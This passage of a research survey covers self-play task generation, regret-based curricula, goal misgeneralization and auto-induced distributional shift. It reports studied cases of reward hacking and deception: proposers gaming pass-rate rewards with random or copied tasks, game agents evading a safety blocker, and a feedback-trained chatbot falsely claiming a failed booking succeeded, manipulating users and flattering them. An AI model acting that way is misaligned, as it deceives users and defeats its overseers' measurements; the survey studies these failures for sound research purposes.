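A proposer cannot arrange for the solver to succeed exactly once in eight attempts, so the rewards in the third and fourth rows favor easier tasks than they seem to. If the true pass rate is p and the solver makes n attempts, the expected reward in the third row is (1 − p) − (1 − p)ⁿ. It peaks at a pass rate of 26% for eight attempts and 6% for 64 attempts, so measuring s more precisely pushes the proposer toward harder tasks. The bug-planting reward peaks at the same pass rate, whatever the value of α. Wei and colleagues put this pass rate at around 20%.

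Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with four of these rewards, keeping everything else the same. The model averaged 35.8% on 11 benchmarks before training. The average rose to 40.7% with Absolute Zero's reward, 41.4% with a reward of 1 for every task with mixed results, 43.6% with R-Zero's reward and 44.9% with the variance reward. The two rewards that peak at a 50% success rate did best, though the gap between them is small.

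### Regret and generated levels

Unsupervised environment design is the name for methods that automatically generate or select game levels and simulated environments to suit the learner's current abilities. Many of these methods reward the generator for regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level and the learner's own:

regret(π, x) = max V(π′, x) − V(π, x),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could do better, and so does a maze the learner has mastered. Regret is high on levels that are solvable but that the learner fails.

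A middling pass rate p also doesn't imply high regret. If a fair coin flip decides a level's outcome, every policy succeeds half the time, so the level has zero regret even though p(1 − p) is at its maximum.

Usually nobody knows the best achievable score, so PAIRED, introduced by Dennis and colleagues in 2020, estimates it with a second learner, the antagonist. The generator's reward is the antagonist's score minus that of the first learner, the protagonist. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) shows how this can go wrong in a car-racing game, where PAIRED often generated simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist.

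Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) draws random levels instead of using a trained generator. It estimates each level's regret from the learner's errors in predicting its own reward, and keeps the levels with the highest estimates in a buffer. In the robust version, the learner trains only on levels from this buffer. ACCEL, a later method, also makes small edits to the stored levels and keeps the variants with high estimated regret.

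In theory, a learner trained against a regret-maximizing generator ends up with a minimax-regret policy, whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible. Training may then stagnate. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that the generator samples only levels where regret cannot fall further, even if the learner could still improve on other levels. Regret cannot fall further if, for example, two levels look identical but require opposite moves, because no policy can do well on both.

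High estimated regret can result from a poor curriculum, but it can also persist because the learner has become worse at learning. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, trained agents on simulated physics puzzles and found that, in the most complex setting, PLR kept prioritizing levels that the agent rarely solved. Limiting the size of the network's weights and changing how the network predicted reward raised the share of evaluation tasks solved, even though the rule for selecting levels stayed the same.

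### How a curriculum can teach wrong beliefs

Some facts about a level are hidden from the agent. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car on roads that occasionally have ice, which is hard to see in advance. A curriculum should include plenty of ice so that the car learns to handle it. But if half the training roads have ice, the car may learn that ice is common and drive too slowly in good weather.

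Jiang and colleagues call this curriculum-induced covariate shift. Their simplest experiment is a game in which the agent must choose between an apple and a banana without knowing which is correct. A correct apple is worth 3 points, a correct banana 10, and a wrong choice nothing. If the apple is correct in 70% of levels, always choosing it earns 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 points on average, while always choosing the banana earns 10 × 0.3 = 3. The banana is the better choice unless the apple is correct in more than 10/13 (about 77%) of levels.

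Suppose a curriculum makes the apple correct in 90% of training levels. Choosing the apple then earns 2.7 points on average and choosing the banana only 1, so the agent learns to choose the apple. Its training score of 2.7 looks good, but under the true frequencies it earns 2.1, while choosing the banana would earn 3.

In the earlier example of the two corridors, the best policy also depended on the start distribution, but that was because the network was too small to tell the corridors apart. A larger network would not help with the fruit, because nothing on the screen reveals the answer.

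The shift is harmless if the agent's observations determine the hidden fact and the curriculum doesn't completely exclude any situation that can occur in reality. For example, a maze curriculum can use far more dead ends than real mazes contain if the agent can see the whole maze. The shift causes harm only when the agent must guess, because its best guess depends on how often each possibility occurs.

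A learned generator of adversarial prompts could also affect safety training. Suppose 1% of people who ask an ambiguous question intend harm, refusing an innocent person does 1 unit of harm, and helping a malicious one does 20. Answering then does 0.2 units of harm per request on average and refusing does 0.99, so the model should answer. If the generator makes half the requests malicious, answering does 10 units of harm on average and refusing does 0.5, so a model trained on those prompts would learn to refuse everyone.

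### SAMPLR's correction

The simplest remedy is to let the curriculum control only the visible features of a level and to draw the hidden facts at their true frequencies. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding. In the fruit game, the curriculum could then increase the number of rooms the agent has to cross but not change how often the apple is correct. But the agent would seldom practice with rare hidden facts, such as ice.

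SAMPLR lets the curriculum choose icy roads but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each step, it uses the true frequencies and the agent's observations so far to work out how likely each possible set of hidden facts is. It samples one set, puts a second simulator in the matching state, and carries out the agent's action there. The agent learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator, while the first continues with the level the curriculum chose.

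In the driving experiment, each track has its own ice rate, averaging 1 in 16, or about 6%. At the start of any track, the second simulator therefore puts ice on about 6% of the tiles ahead, even if the real track is mostly ice. If 10 of the first 20 tiles turn out to be icy, Bayes' rule raises the figure to 31%. So the agent can practice on very icy tracks and learn to slow down after meeting ice, without learning to expect ice everywhere.

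In the fruit game, agents had to cross up to eight rooms, kicking down locked doors, to reach the fruit. Each agent trained for 200 million steps. Agents that trained on random levels with the true frequencies struggled to get through the rooms and leveled off at about 1 point. PLR did worst, because its curriculum kept switching the correct fruit to whichever one the agent was not choosing. PLR with naive grounding did best. SAMPLR is equivalent to naive grounding in this game, where the hidden fact affects only the final reward.

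The two methods give different results in the driving game because ice affects the whole journey. The agents were trained on short random tracks and tested on longer ones modeled on Formula 1 circuits. The table shows average scores over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | PLR | PLR with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequencies | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
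| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding under the true frequencies and did better on icy tracks, where its lead was statistically significant at ice rates of 40% and above. PLR was worst in every row because it trained the agent on less ice than random sampling did, not because it made the car too cautious. It probably chose less ice because scores are higher on dry tracks, which leaves more room for regret. A curriculum's bias can therefore be the opposite of what its designers expect.

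SAMPLR requires the true frequencies and a simulator that can restore an exact state. The rules of a game of chance supply the frequencies, but for a self-driving car they would have to be estimated from data about real roads, and an error in the estimates would again teach the agent wrong beliefs.

### Regret and goal misgeneralization

A rule that selects high-regret levels could find the cases in which a learned goal differs from the intended one. For example, an agent that was meant to get a coin but learned to run to the end of the level has high regret on levels where the coin is somewhere else. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examines this idea in theory and in three maze games.

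Suppose a level's score lies between 0 and 1, and the wrong goal conflicts with the right one in a fraction c of training levels. A policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most c on average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average, it may produce this policy whenever c is no larger than ε. With c = 0.005 and ε = 0.01, the policy scores close enough to the best for training to stop there, even if the goals conflict in every level in actual use.

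A regret-maximizing generator would show that policy only conflicting levels, so the policy's full loss on them would count. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the best worst-case regret is also within ε of the best possible score on any distribution of levels that the generator can produce. The proof assumes that the agent can see the level, which is also why the curriculum can safely exaggerate the share of conflicting levels here but not the share of icy roads.

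In one game, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner during training. In another, the cheese is nearly always on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and keys are usually scarce, so a mouse that simply hoards keys does well. The researchers varied the share of conflicting levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, then tested the agents only on conflicting levels.

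Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until conflicting levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Langosco and colleagues had found 2% sufficient in CoinRun, so the share needed depends on the task. All the regret-based methods produced the right goal in the corner game when 1% of levels were conflicting. The strongest combination, ACCEL given the exact best achievable score, was robust in all three games at every share above zero.

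Exact regret is rarely known, though. In the maze experiments, it was computed by solving each maze with a separate algorithm. A more realistic estimate subtracts the agent's current average score on a level from the highest score it has ever achieved there. This estimate failed in the key game because an agent that hoards keys seldom achieves a high score on conflicting levels by accident. The estimated regret was therefore too low, and ACCEL did worse than training on random levels.

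A generator also cannot select a level it never encounters. When the random levels contained no conflicts, ACCEL could learn the right goal only if its edits could create them, for instance by moving the cheese. Even then, the reward has to be correct on these unusual levels, and a designer who didn't foresee a situation may not have specified the right reward for it. Regret-based selection reduces goal misgeneralization in these small games, but it depends on a varied generator, a good estimate of regret and a reliable reward.

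### Proposers with nothing left to teach

Wei and colleagues' system uses self-play, with a single 32-billion-parameter language model as both proposer and solver. As proposer, the model explores a real software project, introduces a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would expose it. Automatic checks confirm that previously passing tests now fail and that each changed file contributes to the bug. As solver, the model receives the removed tests and tries to repair the code, usually making eight attempts.

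This training raised the model's scores by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. It also beat training on human-written problem descriptions and tests in the same projects. Both benchmarks are fixed sets of real software problems, so these gains came from improvement in the policy.

Yet Wei and colleagues argue that this kind of self-play would eventually stop teaching the solver anything. A chess player can maximize its reward only by playing better, but a proposer maximizes its reward by keeping the solver's pass rate at a particular value. It may find ways to do so that don't depend on the solver's ability.

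In one strategy, called the dominant challenger, the proposer writes a test that passes at random, say 25% of the time, whatever the solver does. If the rules require tests to be repeatable, the proposer can derive a pseudo-random result from the text of the solver's code. The same code then always gets the same result, but different solutions still pass or fail arbitrarily. If the proposer cannot change the tests, it can hide a random failure in the program and scramble the rest of the code so that nobody can find it. The proposer gets its maximum reward, but the solver has nothing to learn.

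When a random number decides whether a solver passes a test, the true regret is zero because no solver can do better than chance. But if solvers pass 25% of the time, an estimate that subtracts the average past result from the best one would put the regret at 0.75 after a single success.

The tunnel-vision challenger needs much less freedom. It finds one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust and proposes only that kind. For example, if the solver gets better at long multiplication, the challenger just adds digits. It can also chain independent problems together, so that the solver must get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right half the time, a chain of two has a pass rate of 25%. If the solver improves to 90% on each problem, the challenger needs a chain of 13 to keep the pass rate at 25%, and at 99% it needs a chain of 138. The solver improves for a while, but only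 at one narrow skill.

These arguments are theoretical, and the model did not adopt either strategy in the reported 150-step training runs. The proposer did fail in a simpler way when the instructions just asked for bugs, making trivial one-line changes such as replacing a 0 with a 1. Telling it to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo past improvements made training more effective.

Wei and colleagues recommend basing tasks on large amounts of real code and not letting the proposer optimize for too long. This seems to sacrifice little performance, since results hardly changed when they replaced the pass-rate reward with one that only checked whether a bug was valid. They suspect that the proposer can't learn enough about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number based on eight attempts. *CompassPlay* found a similarly small effect for Absolute Zero's reward. Compared with training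 only the solver, using this reward raised average accuracy on coding from 55.0% to 56.9%, but not on mathematics, where it went from 48.0% to 47.7%. The solver-only figures come from a single run.

### Gains that fade after a few rounds

R-Zero alternates between training a proposer and training a solver, starting both from the same model. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) ran it for five rounds. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% after three rounds, then fell to 42.9% by the fifth. A model twice the size also peaked early but lost much less, finishing at 53.1%, compared with 49.2% before training.

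Li and colleagues blame repetition. R-Zero penalizes questions that share many words with others in the same batch, but the proposer can still reuse questions from earlier rounds or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into the same puzzle about cars and wheels. The share of new questions that another language model judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84% during training, even though the falling penalty suggested growing variety.

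R-Diverse compares each question with those from all previous rounds. It first translates the question into a short program that would solve it, so that questions with the same solution method look alike. It also mixes some old questions back into the solver's training. The share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and accuracy with the smaller model kept rising, reaching 52.6% after five rounds. Accuracy reached only 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.8% without the translation into programs.

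Besides repetition, incorrect training answers may also be a cause. R-Zero trains the solver on its own most common answers, and Liu and colleagues note that the share of these that were correct fell from 79% to 63%. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that repeatedly trained on its own answers to mathematics problems. The model's average score rose from 45.3% to 50.6% by the third round. Further rounds helped little or did harm.

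The pass rate on new questions could not have shown whether the solver was improving. Li and colleagues tested solvers from different rounds of R-Diverse on 200 questions from each round. The next table shows part of the result.

| | Untrained solver | Solver after round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from round 1 | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Questions from round 5 | 39.0% | 47.0% |

The proposer was paired with the untrained solver in round 1 and with the solver from round 4 in round 5, so the pass rate it aimed at moved only from 47.5% to 47.0%. The policy effect was +10.5 percentage points, but harder questions produced a start effect of −8.5 points, and the interaction was −2.5 points. With only 200 questions per round, the interaction could easily be due to chance.

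Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for SPICE by holding one role fixed at an early stage of training. The early solver's pass rate fell from 55% to 35% as its questions came from later versions of the proposer. The pass rate on the early proposer's questions rose from 55% to 85% as the solver improved. Anyone who saves old versions of both roles can run this test.

### Checking tasks and checking answers

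Designers can protect a self-play system by rejecting faulty tasks before training or by scoring answers against the correct ones. Pu, Weng and colleagues tested these defenses separately in *Survive or Collapse* (2026). A proposer wrote short Python programs with inputs, and a solver had to predict what each program would print. To reject faulty tasks, they used a gate that admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully twice and printed the same thing both times. With the gate off, almost anything could enter.

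The solver received either a grounded reward of 1 for the correct output or a reward based on agreement. The agreement reward was k/16 for an answer that matched k of the 16 answers in its group, counting itself, whether or not the answer was correct. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had given as correct.

The researchers repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language whose programs always return a single integer. The table gives final accuracy on held-out tasks.

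| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python | Integer language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correctness | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Own claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Correctness | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Correctness | Own claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
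| Off | Agreement | Own claim | 0.7% | 18% |

Every run with the gate improved, and every Python run without it collapsed. Under the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer on every attempt, right or wrong. Under the correctness reward, the training pool filled with programs whose output varied from run to run, so even an accurate solver could not predict it. The integer language has no such programs, and the solver trained there with the correctness reward stayed near its starting level without a gate.

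Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward, which fits their Python results. But a gate may not make an agreement reward safe in general. Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed after 400 to 600 steps under a very similar reward, although its mathematics problems were all valid. Pu and colleagues' runs lasted at most 700 steps. The gated runs also eventually stopped improving, as the proposer ran out of new problems and fewer than 1% of its tasks entered the pool.

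The paper also describes a "Grounded Proposer Paradox". When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, a proposer that used true outputs made the Python solver collapse faster than one that used its own claims. Pu and colleagues suggest that the first proposer's cleaner programs made it easier for the solver's answers to converge. The evidence is mixed, because in the integer language the run with true outputs finished 20 points higher.

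Partly opening the gate to faulty programs caused damage that some measurements did not show. The researchers admitted a fixed share of these programs, using the agreement reward and the proposer's own claims. With 5% admitted, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, while held-out accuracy fell only from 67.4% to 66.8%. With 40% admitted, held-out accuracy on predicting outputs dropped to 0.4%, but an average that included other kinds of tasks was 32.9%, slightly above its level before training.

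### Tying tasks to documents or to useful change

SPICE gives the proposer information that the solver lacks. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer the passage supports, and the solver must answer without seeing the passage. Early in training, the proposer used a passage about the solar system to write a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later, it used the same passage to write a question about the distance between an imaginary planet and its star, which the solver had to work out from the conditions for a perfect eclipse.

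On Qwen3-4B-Base, SPICE averaged 44.9%, compared with 39.5% for R-Zero, 40.7% for Absolute Zero, and 43.0% for training on questions from a fixed 32-billion-parameter model. In a separate comparison, removing the documents lowered SPICE's average from 43.9% to 40.7%. Documents provide new facts, more reliable answers, and more varied questions, but this comparison does not show how much each contributed.

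*CompassPlay* changes the proposer's reward instead. Two tasks with the same pass rate can differ greatly in how much they teach, so the method estimates whether practice on a task would help with a chosen set of reference problems. Let g be the gradient of the solver's error on a verified solution to the new task. This is the direction in which the error rises fastest as the network's weights change, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let h be the gradient for the reference problems. A small training step of size η on the new task lowers the reference error by approximately

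η · (g · h),

where g · h is the inner product. A task could make this number large just by having a large gradient, so the proposer earns the cosine of the angle between g and h, which depends only on their directions. Tasks that the solver always or never solves still earn no such reward.

With 32 mathematics problems as the reference, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on coding tasks it wrote itself. The mathematics problems influenced which coding tasks the proposer wrote, but the solver never trained directly on those problems. Over three runs, average accuracy was 58.4% on coding benchmarks and 50.4% on mathematics, compared with 56.9% and 47.7% under Absolute Zero's reward. The mathematics result varied by nearly 3 points between runs, so that gain is uncertain.

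The new reward also had a loophole. In a second experiment, on proving theorems, the proposer was shown a theorem that the solver had already proved and had to write a related one. The proof of the original served as the reference, and the easiest way to match its gradient was to copy the theorem. After 75 rounds, 96% of the eligible tasks were close copies, many with only the names changed. The researchers suppressed the copying by multiplying the reward by 1 − J, where J is the share of words that the two theorems have in common. The corrected method proved as many of the 3,323 target theorems as a pass-rate reward did in 150 rounds and used 40% less computing time, but each method was run only once.

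## Learners that change which inputs they receive

In self-play, a proposer with its own reward decides what the solver practices on. A learner can also influence its future inputs through its own actions. It may then raise its score by creating easier situations, even if nobody meant to give it that choice.

### Replaying an easy level and falling from a height

In the Atari game *Road Runner*, the player earns points by eating birdseed while a coyote chases them. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a known exploit in which agents die on purpose at a precise moment so that they repeat part of the first level. They earn more points there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master.

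If an episode is a whole game, its start has not changed, so the higher score comes from a change in the policy. But we can also treat each stretch of a level as having its own start, in which case the agent has shifted the start distribution toward stretches it already plays well. Treating the stretches separately makes it easier to see that an agent who keeps returning to the first level gets little practice on the second.

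This behavior was hard to suppress. Saunders and colleagues trained a neural network, the blocker, to imitate a person who blocked any move that would lose a life on the first level. An early version stopped the usual exploit, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote, and the blocker apparently did not classify this position as dangerous. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the training examples and retrained the blocker, deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

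Evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and mutate the best-scoring designs, can shape the starting position. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' accounts of unexpected results from these algorithms, including one from 1994. Karl Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures and scored them on their average speed over ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped they would walk or crawl, but they grew tall and rigid and fell over. A rigid pole of height L that topples without sliding moves its center horizontally by L/2, so a taller pole scores higher without taking a step. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature settle before scoring began, which removed the energy stored in its initial stance.

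Changing the score but not the starting conditions can leave those conditions open to exploitation. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jump, and first measured the greatest height their center of gravity reached. Some evolved into motionless towers. He then measured how far off the ground the block that started lowest rose. Evolution produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole, which toppled and swung their foot into the air. Some scored nearly ten times higher than the earlier jumpers without jumping.

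### Better predictions or easier users

Suppose a news site's recommender predicts clicks with 90% accuracy for half its users and 50% for the rest, or 70% overall. If the recommendations irritate the second group and enough of them leave that they make up only a tenth of the audience, overall accuracy rises to 86%. The whole gain of 16 percentage points is a start effect, because the recommender has not become better at predicting any user's clicks.

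*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in an algorithm's inputs that its own behavior causes. For example, a recommender can change who uses a site or what the remaining users like to click on. If a crash predictor trained in summer is used on snowy roads, its inputs also change, but the predictor did not cause the change.

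Such shifts can be desirable. A collision warning is meant to make collisions rarer, which also changes the data its makers would use to train the next version. But a recommender is meant to predict what its existing users want, and driving away unpredictable readers doesn't serve that purpose. The accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of shift, because it doesn't depend on how the algorithm achieved the result.

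Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if the behavior would improve the score. It is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behavior more often than chance. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way. For example, an incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. It stays hidden from an algorithm that learns only from the current click, because its training doesn't link a recommendation to who visits next week. Even a revealed incentive may not be pursued, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles would drive readers away.

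### Two unit tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to find out which algorithms reveal these incentives. The tests are simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

In the first, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. The intended solution is to predict zero for both, which minimizes the expected squared error at the current step. However, whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting zero for both gives a total expected error of 2 per step. The learner can reduce this total to about 1.25 by repeatedly predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number, which raises the error on that number from 1 to about 1.25 but makes the first number perfectly predictable.

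The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward at each step.

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more at the current step but reduces the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers set the agent's discount factor to zero, so it should maximize only its current reward and always defect. It fails the test if it mostly cooperates, because cooperation here represents any sacrifice of present performance that makes future inputs more favorable.

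Learners given ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop, a second process that adjusts the first. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at set intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. With this outer loop, learners often failed both tests even though the score was the same, especially in large populations with short intervals.

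### How an outer loop uncovers the incentive

Part of the explanation is that the outer loop has a longer time horizon than the inner algorithm. It compares learners on the last step of each interval, by which time a learner that cooperated earlier is benefiting from it. The inner algorithm remains myopic, but the outer loop keeps the learners whose behavior happens to benefit them later.

This cannot explain why learners also failed when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop also exploits a correlation: a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step, and is therefore in the favorable state. Suppose five learners are all cooperating and earning 0, and one switches to defecting. It earns 0.5 at first, so the outer loop copies it. Soon both defectors have also defected on the previous step, so they earn −0.5, and the outer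 loop starts replacing them with cooperators.

The researchers tested the two explanations with algorithms that had only one of these properties. An outer loop that maximized total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as the first explanation predicts. To test the second, they used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each move from past rewards, without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent kept cooperating most of the time, although it was also supposed to be myopic. But these runs had a contrived start, with a false memory of a bad defection and a favorable first state, and without them the agent always learned to defect. The experiment shows that the failure can occur without an outer loop, but gives no reason to think such failures are common.

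### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping, which runs several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. If a learner sacrifices something to improve its environment, the benefit goes to the next learner placed there.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why swapping should work. Without swapping, a lone cooperator among defectors settles at a score of 0 while the others earn −0.5, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. With swapping, the cooperator always follows a defector and earns −1. The learner that follows the cooperator earns 0.5, and the rest still earn −0.5. The cooperator now has the lowest score, so the outer loop replaces it first.

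In both unit tests, swapping reduced failures nearly to the level of ordinary training. It also prevented Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

The argument requires more copies than steps in an interval. Otherwise, a learner could improve an environment and return to it before the outer loop scores the learner. The copies must also not influence one another, and they must stay similar enough that one way of behaving suits them all. This last condition failed in the researchers' third experiment.

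### A simulated news recommender

The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user arrived, a small neural network chose an article to put at the top, and the user clicked on something. If the top article interested the user, that type of user became more likely to return. Seeing the article also increased their interest in its topic.

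The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the site, and repeated the experiment 20 times. In one condition, an outer loop replaced the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps, while the other condition had no outer loop. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted almost entirely of a single type of user. The rules of the simulation make some drift inevitable, so its occurrence is not a finding about real websites, but the difference between the two conditions is informative. The outer loop raised accuracy faster, but it also changed the audience and its interests faster, and changed interests more overall.

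Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Those with the outer loop had caused less shift than the others when accuracy was below 60%, and more when it was above. They conclude that only relatively strong learners can take advantage of the incentive. However, accuracy also depends on the shift, since a uniform audience is easier to predict, so the 60% threshold is not a clean measure of skill. Scoring the recommenders on the original mix of users, with their original interests, would show how much of the gain in accuracy came from skill.

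Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift caused by the outer loop, and it hampered learning when there was no outer loop. The experiment used 20 copies and an interval of ten steps, so a shortage of copies did not cause the failure. The copies began with the same users but developed different audiences, so swapping moved a recommender that had learned to serve one audience to a site where its predictions no longer fitted. A company also could not easily divide a real website's users into independent copies, because they talk to one another and follow the same news.

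### Performative prediction

A larger literature studies the same feedback under the name "performative prediction". *Performative Prediction* (2023), an overview of the field, credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding it in 2020. Their framework measures error in the usual way but lets the chosen model influence the data. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a navigation service whose fastest route becomes congested because so many drivers follow its advice.

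In the average score J(π, d) used earlier, the policy π and the start distribution d are separate. Here the distribution depends on the policy, so the score is J(π, d_π), and "best" can mean two things. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would score higher on the distribution it produces. It is performatively optimal if no other policy would score higher when each is scored on its own distribution.

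The first unit test distinguishes performative stability from performative optimality. Predicting zero, the intended behavior, is stable because zero is the best prediction for the numbers that result. Predicting slightly above 0.5, which the researchers count as failure, is as close as possible to performatively optimal. It is not stable, because a learner retrained on the resulting numbers would return to predicting zero.

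Neither performative optimality nor stability guarantees a desirable result. A recommender might be performatively optimal because it has driven away every user it could not predict, and the remaining audience might be stable. According to *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2025), most work has concentrated on stability because finding the optimum requires much stricter conditions. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) objects to treating the problem as a search for equilibrium and argues that institutions should stay involved with the systems they deploy. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) offers practitioners a simpler check based on how strongly a model could change its environment and how severe the change would be.

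### Language models trained on user feedback

Companies can train a chatbot on its users' reactions and then collect new reactions to the updated version, which makes auto-induced shift possible. The evidence covers only parts of that process, and no experiment described here shows a deployed language model raising its score by driving away difficult users.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, some users rewarded a chatbot therapist for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their habits, while treating the others appropriately. The simulation fixed the mix of users, so the study demonstrated that a model can learn to adapt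 its behavior to each user, but not that it can change which users it receives.

In another of their settings, users asked the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool always failed, and admitting this usually earned a bad rating. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the lying stopped, but the chatbot more often talked users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they wanted to travel in such weather. This is closer to the hypothetical system that steers drivers toward easier destinations, because the chatbot replaced a request it could not fulfill with one it could.

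These users were other language models, and the researchers designed the settings to make such behavior rewarding. Williams and colleagues also expected more manipulation when the model could plan over longer conversations. In exploratory runs of up to ten steps, they saw no significant increase in harmful behavior compared with one or two steps. Training was unstable in those runs, so the result is inconclusive.

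In an experiment with real users at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) trained a reward model to predict which replies would receive a heart, a reaction users gave to about one message in a thousand. They then trained chatbots, giving this prediction a different weight for each, and randomly assigned users to them. The chatbot with the highest weight received 28% more hearts per prompt than the baseline.

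The chatbot also began encouraging users to end conversations. Users often give a heart as they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The share of replies containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the chatbot asked about half as many follow-up questions. Because the reported rate counts hearts per prompt, shorter conversations could account for part of the gain. If a user gives one heart at the end of a conversation, shortening it from ten prompts to eight raises the rate from 10% to 12.5%.

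Random assignment makes the groups of users comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable. Han and colleagues found the largest increases in role-play, relationship support and companionship. They also found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. If a chatbot trained for hearts keeps the users who enjoy such conversations and loses the rest, its average would rise further. This is plausible, but the correlation with retention does not test it.

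*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that such an incentive exists. Across two experiments, 1,604 participants read or discussed advice about personal conflicts from either a flattering or a more critical chatbot. Those who got the flattering chatbot rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. The experiments measured stated intentions, so they cannot show who would have come back.

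A company's release process can act as an outer loop that reveals this incentive. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update made GPT-4o too agreeable. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company began withdrawing it three days later. Such trials compare ratings and patterns of use, so they can register effects that training on single replies would miss. The episode shows a model being selected by users' reactions, but not that the model changed who its users were.

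Data from deployed systems cannot easily fill this gap, because the mix of users changes for many reasons. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases received more approval than average and became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers caution that the kinds of people giving feedback may have changed, and they do not attribute the trend to any model.

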